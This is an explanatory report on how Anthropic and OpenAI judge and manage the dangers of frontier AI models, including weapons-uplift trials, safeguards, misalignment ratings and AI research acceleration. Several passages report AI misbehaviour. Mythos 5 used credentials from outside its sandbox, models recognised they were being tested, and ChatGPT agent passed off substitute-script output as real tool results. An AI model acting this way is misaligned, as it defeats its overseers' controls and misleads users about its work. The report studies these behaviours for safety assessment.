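# What risk determinations say about deployed frontier AI models, and whether they justify withdrawal or restriction

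## What is a risk determination, and what can follow from one?

A risk determination is a published finding, by an AI developer or a government body, on how dangerous an AI model is or which protections it needs. The findings discussed here concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public under stricter protections than it had used before, although it said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. In July 2025 its competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it reported no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). If a company cannot rule out that its product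 would help someone make a weapon, should it withdraw the product, or is it enough to limit what the product does and who may use it?

### Capability, safeguards and acceptable risk

People use the word "dangerous" for three different findings. A capability finding concerns what the model could do for a user without safeguards. A safeguards finding concerns the protective measures: training the model to refuse, classifiers (smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), monitoring of accounts, and security for the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). An acceptability finding is a judgement that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is small enough to accept or that the benefits outweigh it.

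All three appear in the ChatGPT agent document. OpenAI tested what the underlying model could do with its refusals removed. It then tested the product with safeguards on, and an internal panel concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. Finally, it listed the remaining risks and gave its reasons for tolerating each one. Someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch, which is a trick that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. A user might also assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking pieces.

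So the label "High" describes the model without its safeguards. Justifying withdrawal also requires findings on how well the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A company that cites its strong classifiers has addressed only the first, and still has to show that whatever gets past them is tolerable.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, the finding that a model's risk was acceptable was easy to miss. Anthropic designed each set of required safeguards to bring risk down to an acceptable level, so a model that met the requirements more or less automatically counted as acceptable. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to estimate the remaining risk for each threat and then separately explain whether the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind (2025) also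 lists "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its process. Making this judgment explicit makes the reasoning easier to inspect, although no test can settle whether a benefit is worth a risk.

Capability findings depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing harm compared with using other available means. The companies define those other means as what was available at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist training. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. A fixed date shows how gains accumulate, whereas every step would look small if a developer compared each model only with the one before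 it. OpenAI gave this reason for its caution over ChatGPT agent, saying that several minor gains can together carry a model over the threshold.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. A model may give a great deal of uplift over 2021 and still add very little risk in 2026 if a rival's equally capable product is easily available. Uplift against a fixed year measures how dangerous the technology has become. Marginal risk matters more for withdrawal because it is closer to what would change if one model disappeared, but it is also the more convenient measure for a company that wants to continue. Anthropic's 2026 policy reflects both facts by allowing arguments from marginal risk while requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and requiring its board to approve the report whenever such an argument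 plays a major role.

### What "cannot be ruled out" means

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger protections. Testing may give a developer good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or good evidence that it falls well short, in which case the developer rules the threshold out. Often the evidence is not good enough for either conclusion, and the developer says the threshold "cannot be ruled out." This phrase describes the state of the evidence as much as the model.

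Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could keep a model under ordinary protections only if it made the case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. The conclusion about one model can also differ between thresholds. Anthropic did not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that calls for ASL-3, its stricter set of deployment and security protections, but it ruled out the need for anything higher. It applied the ASL-3 protections and kept the right to remove them if later tests showed the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

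Doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability can be enough to justify safeguards, partly because tests can miss abilities. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its testers never saw. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. Leaving out a classifier that was needed could also contribute to an attack, which is far worse than annoying some biologists with an unnecessary one. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also said that using its protections early gave it time to test and refine them before it needed them.

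Under this rule, outsiders cannot tell from the stricter protections whether a danger has been established or just not ruled out, and as models improve, the danger will be harder to rule out for more of them. By February 2026, this was already happening with a different Anthropic threshold, on automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) still judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Instead of relying on the capability judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

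Precaution is most persuasive when the response is mild. In both 2025 decisions, doubt led to safeguards that had little effect on most users. Removing a model from everyone is far more disruptive, and the same doubt does not automatically justify it. A mild response is not always enough, though. For capabilities at OpenAI's upper level, "Critical", the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but had paused the Astra work that fell short of its tightened security requirements. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month,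 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### How a developer reaches a determination

A risk determination starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might do harm, by what route, and where they would get stuck without AI. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists worked through how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They marked a step as critical if attackers could not avoid it, it recurred across different kinds of attacker, and AI could play a central part in it. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. That estimate matters because monitoring and account bans need time to work.

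Next the developer turns the threat into a threshold. OpenAI does this only for dangers that pass five tests: there is a plausible route to harm, the company can measure the relevant ability, the harm would be severe, it could not have been caused in the same way with tools from about 2021, and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for ASL-3 was close to OpenAI's High, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The thresholds don't quantify words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", so someone must later judge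 whether a model has reached them.

The developer then tests the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full round of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo them, which meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements in tuning and prompting. Testers use a version without refusals, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only", because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure, and a real attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Asking novices to build a weapon would be unethical, so testers use proxies, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures, and compare the model's scores with experts' scores. Different proxies can give conflicting results. Every model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of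 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but every model fell below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols.

Outside specialists help assess how much actual uplift such scores reflect. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried the helpful-only ChatGPT agent on selected tasks. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with it and rated how much it would help users of different skill levels. Separate tests examined the finished product with its safeguards on. For these, OpenAI had specialists with relevant doctorates look for jailbreaks, and it gave early access to two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

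The company makes the decision itself. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if it needed stricter protections, another on safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final determination. Before release, they shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The public gets a system card at launch, which describes the tests and the reasoning, but not in full. OpenAI's card summarises an internal safeguards report and leaves out details that could help attackers. Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy has also required Risk Reports, which now appear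 every three to six months and cover all the company's publicly deployed models.

Several outside parties review models or risk decisions, but their roles are limited. Government testers found weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI then fixed, but OpenAI's procedure gave them no power to stop the launch. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its own procedure, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's 2026 policy adds independent reviewers who can publish their disagreements with a Risk Report. Anthropic must use them only if the Trust requests it, or if a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

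### The possible responses

A developer that has found a danger, or failed to exclude one, can choose among measures that run from mild to irreversible.

| Response | What the developer does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Scans conversations, bans offenders, may alert the police | Everyone except banned users |
| Refusals and classifiers | Trains the model to decline and blocks dangerous exchanges automatically | Everyone, without certain answers |
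| Vetted access | Reserves sensitive but useful answers for customers it has checked | Everyone, with fewer limits for some |
| Limited release | Offers the model, or one of its functions, to a selected group | The selected group |
| Suspension | Takes the model offline until it meets some condition | Nobody, for a time |
| Permanent withdrawal | Takes the model offline for good | No customer |
| Deletion of weights | Destroys the trained model itself | Nobody, the developer included |

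Restrictions, which range from monitoring to limited release, keep the model in service but limit what it answers, who may use it or which functions are on. Withdrawal takes a model already in use away from all its users, either temporarily through suspension or permanently. Developers usually combine several restrictions. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which allows or blocks the answer. Human reviewers can also ban accounts. OpenAI also planned to give vetted life-science customers detailed answers on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, while still blocking help with making weapons.

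Intermediate measures are also possible. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could use a weaker model to answer questions in one risky field and leave the rest of the service unchanged, and it committed to prefer the adequate stopgap that disrupted customers least. The policy also provided for taking a model offline, and for deleting its weights, if stopgaps failed. Deletion addresses theft rather than misuse by customers, since a suspended model is still on the company's servers, where someone could steal it. Most of the table does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall copies once they are in circulation.

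Ordinary retirement and withdrawal on grounds of risk both make a model unavailable, but retirement implies no finding about danger. A company retires an old model because a newer one, usually more capable, has made it redundant or too costly to run. Withdrawal on grounds of risk instead means moving to a less capable model, and Anthropic's 2025 policy accordingly called for a substitute that fell below the threshold.

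Deciding not to release a model differs from withdrawing one that is already in use. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 interrupted work inside the company but took nothing away from the public, because OpenAI had not yet released the model. Withdrawal is more disruptive because people have already built their work around the product. By then, the developer also has some record of how people use the model and which attacks succeed, whereas before release it has only its tests.

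## What has Anthropic concluded about Claude Opus 4 and its successors?

Before May 2025, Anthropic released every model under ASL-2, the baseline protections in its policy. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out under ASL-2 in February 2025 because Anthropic judged it far enough below the company's weapons threshold not to need the stricter ASL-3 protections. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the biology tests, and Anthropic expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model, which was Claude Opus 4, even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them.

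### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" who want to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has in mind people with something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

Anthropic could not rule this ability out for Opus 4. It was still evaluating the model at release, so a return to ASL-2 remained possible. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, remained below the threshold.

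Anthropic also ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections on Opus 4. That level concerns models that could help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, either by designing new weapons or by greatly speeding up existing work. The Claude 4 system card reports that Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the automated tests for this level, and that red-teamers (experts who play the attacker) thought the model unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons. Anthropic described its thinking about state programmes as preliminary.

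Anthropic called the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 "a precautionary and provisional action". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes this phrase and questions whether the tests supported the decision.

### What the tests found

The central evidence was a trial that compared people using Claude with people who had no AI help. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

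The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio to the control group, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 in an earlier round. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic's threat analysis put acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 or less and significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. That caution was reasonable, because the ratio would have exceeded 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and in groups this small a difference of three points could easily be chance. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift, since with the control group at 25%, even perfect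 scores in the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of only 4.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

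The most worrying automated results came from two long virology tasks, in which a model had to use software tools to design a workflow and laboratory protocols by itself. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as grounds for ruling the threshold out and scores above 80% as grounds for ruling it in. With credit for the best of several attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the two cutoffs, so its clearance depended on the other evidence.

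Other tests showed less danger. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and Sonnet 3.7's score of 18. No model could design DNA fragments that both assembled into a working product and evaded screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A multiple-choice virology test could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, because even Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1%.

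Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration handled nuclear and radiological testing, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

Being able to write a plan also doesn't mean being able to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. But the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a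 barrier than many experts believe. With only eight people and simple procedures, the pilot is weak evidence about both Claude's uplift and the importance of hands-on skill. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In the planning trial, Opus 4 was much more useful than the internet for one part of making a weapon. The trial cannot show how many more people could have made one with the model's help, and Anthropic said it was unsure how to estimate that from the result.

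### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic designed the protections on Opus 4 narrowly, to stop the model from helping someone through an extended weapons project, because its advisers thought most of the danger lay in long processes that require repeated help. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time, slower systems looked for problems afterwards, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate science.

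Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees needed a second person's approval for access, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, so that a thief would take longer to copy such a large file.

Anthropic said that ASL-3 did not address harms unrelated to these weapons or defend against jailbreaks that work only in particular cases. It was also not meant to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also said that its security measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers who target the company specifically.

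### From "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed"

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final answer on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In September 2025 it still described the protections as a precaution, and it had applied them only to the Opus 4 family. By then it had turned its attention to the next level, ASL-4. In the card for Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4, it reported tests aimed at ruling out that level. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it added a virology trial for ASL-4 and red-teaming with CAISI.

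Anthropic changed its risk categories in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the company's models together. The report introduced two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It keeps most of the old ASL-3 wording but drops nuclear and radiological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

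Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as its most capable model up to April 2026. According to a summary of the card in hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. The model could supply specific, usable information that saved even experts a great deal of time. Yet Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", taking into account the classifiers, access controls and security around the model.

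Anthropic ran another virology trial for Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, by hugobowne, reports from the card that participants who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 27% in the control group to 68% in the best-equipped Mythos group, a ratio of about 2.5, which is almost the same as Opus 4's in the 2025 trial. The tasks differed, so the similar ratios do not show that the models were equally dangerous, but they do suggest that Anthropic did not base its finding on the ratio alone.

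Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June 2026. That month Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that passed risky cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to selected partners. Later in June the US government forced both offline temporarily.

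Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for general use once it trusted the model's safeguards, though it said that without them the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage. In a later post on its biology safeguards, the company said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The safeguards made the model less useful to biologists, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers could not yet rely on Fable 5.

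### The August 2026 Risk Report

On August 14 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered its models up to mid-July. It rated the risk from both known and novel chemical and biological weapons as low, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The rating for known weapons was up from "very low" because Anthropic had discovered that its biological classifiers had not been running on contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and began in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and a missing filter is not evidence that anyone misused the model. But for eleven months Anthropic had based its risk estimates on a protection that was partly absent.

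It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" for high-stakes settings. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5 and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. The August assessment centred on Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

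On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate catastrophic harm from a model misaligned in this way. The low risk rating therefore depends more on the models being well behaved than on Anthropic's ability to contain a misaligned one.

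That makes the quality of the behavioural tests especially important. One limitation Anthropic listed in the report is that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Outside checks on the report were limited. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can call for an independent review, had not requested one.

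### The autumn models

Anthropic continued to release a less restricted version alongside a public model. On September 1 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Later that month Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and rated the model's misalignment risk as low.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic tested them for CB-2 by asking teams of specialists to work on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the results from the card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said that without the model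 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its conclusion. The objection is fair, because the days saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and an outsider cannot tell whether another doubling would be enough to reach CB-2.

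The results on misalignment were mixed. Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admitted made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic kept the "low" rating, relying also on monitoring during training and on outside testing by UK AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design.

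| Model | Date | Anthropic's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Sufficiently far below the ASL-3 threshold | Public release under ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 threshold not ruled out; ASL-4 ruled out | Public release under ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Below the ASL-3 threshold | Public release without ASL-3 protections |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 probably crossed; known-weapons risk very low but not negligible | Release to selected partners |
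| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Serious potential for misuse without safeguards; alignment risk of Fable 5 very low | Fable for the public with classifiers; Mythos for selected partners |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | No more capable overall than Fable 5; no new alignment concerns | Public release |
| Model 2 | August 2026 | Misalignment risk low, in a joint assessment with Mythos 5 | Internal use only |
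| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not; misalignment risk low | Public release with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-2 not reached; misalignment risk low; AI research threshold not met, with doubt | Fable for the public with classifiers; Mythos for vetted organisations |

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its models could give significant help with known weapons, and by 2026 it had found that they probably could. Its main response stayed much the same. It used classifiers for the public and exempted people it had checked. It restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly, but CB-1 alone cannot explain that decision, because Anthropic later offered Opus 5.5 to the public after finding that it had also reached CB-1.

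### The dispute over AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. In the 2026 version, this threshold depends mainly on whether AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Fast progress could leave Anthropic too little time to build safeguards for each new model, even if the model it just released does no harm.

Critics had doubted Anthropic's evidence on this subject for a year. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that wunan shared on LessWrong, pointed out that Opus 4.5 had scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research. Heavy users inside the company reported a median twofold gain in productivity. Wijk suspected that they were exaggerating, but he saw very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration soon. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed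 the February Risk Report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR objected to the small size and framing of a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up research then rose quickly. In August it said that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this danger, but with less conviction, because its best tests had become too easy. The Opus 5.5 card in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7.

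METR published a far more detailed investigation on November 5. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed staff. They measured progress with an index that combines benchmark results into one score, and included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, but it thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

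METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity gains, around twelvefold with the newest internal model, but METR treated these as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's doubts about the index, which measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real progress. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

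Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed about parts of the evidence.

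Four days later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." But on November 10, in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy applies where the company observes or expects the specified acceleration. Anthropic based the new determination on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done.

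Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. The card put the acceleration at 1.88, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and when Anthropic recalculated the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Ajeya Cotra of METR also read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has a partial answer, because the 1.88 describes the company's whole rate of progress and the threshold concerns AI's contribution. If AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

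That answer gives reason to doubt that Mythos 5.2 had reached a doubling, but it does not rule one out. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that a result just on the safe side of the line was too close to clear Opus 4. Eighteen months later, it accepted a similarly narrow margin when it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The distinction has mattered less in practice since November 10, when Anthropic admitted that the threshold applies to the company.

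In an earlier amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it did not then expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of that work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. McCandlish promised a further report on the company's pace of progress, with new safety and security measures, in the weeks after METR's findings.

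## What has OpenAI concluded about ChatGPT agent and its successors?

OpenAI first set out how it would rate dangerous abilities in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or below. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o Medium overall for its ability to persuade people, and its first reasoning model, o1, Medium overall for both persuasion and help with weapons. Early in 2025 OpenAI began to warn that its models were close to High in biology. By July it was describing the models before ChatGPT agent as "already on the cusp" of that level.

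### What High and Critical mean

In April 2025 OpenAI cut the four levels in its Preparedness Framework to two. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework and kept three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human |
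| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have done in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months |

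OpenAI now rates models without counting their safeguards, so it can release a model rated High, which its 2023 rules did not allow.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, pointed out that the biology threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also called the High threshold in cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely demanding. OpenAI later described High in cybersecurity more concretely. According to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, a model at that level could produce working attacks on unknown flaws or assist stealthy intrusions into companies.

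### The ChatGPT agent decision

OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. It had seen only a small improvement over models that were already close to the threshold, but argued that such gains add up.

Some model must be the first to cross the threshold, but that argument cannot show that it was ChatGPT agent rather than its predecessor o3 or a later model. OpenAI used the argument to justify a precaution, which is about as much as it can support.

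The laboratory tests had hardly moved. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On the questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model OpenAI tested but stayed below the median expert's 42%. The experts were 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their consensus answers scored 54%. (In 2026 OpenAI described the same 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so it is unclear exactly what the higher figure represents.)

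The models did better on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote questions that only someone who had tried a protocol or knew the right people could answer. Every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. The models probably did better here than on the protocol test partly because these questions were multiple choice, and recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

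The clearest gain was in searching the scientific literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard questions whose answers were in one publication or a specific few. ChatGPT agent got four right, and o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and the gap overstates the general difference between the two systems because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. When it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results from the tool. Even so, SecureBio thought that ChatGPT agent's skill at finding and combining many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that a malicious user would value.

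The seven outside experts who tried the system without refusals rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it answered questions almost as well as a specialist but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. In their view, graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. It could reduce days of their research to minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack the practical skill and judgement. The system also made mistakes that could lead a semi-experienced user to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a persistent novice with resources.

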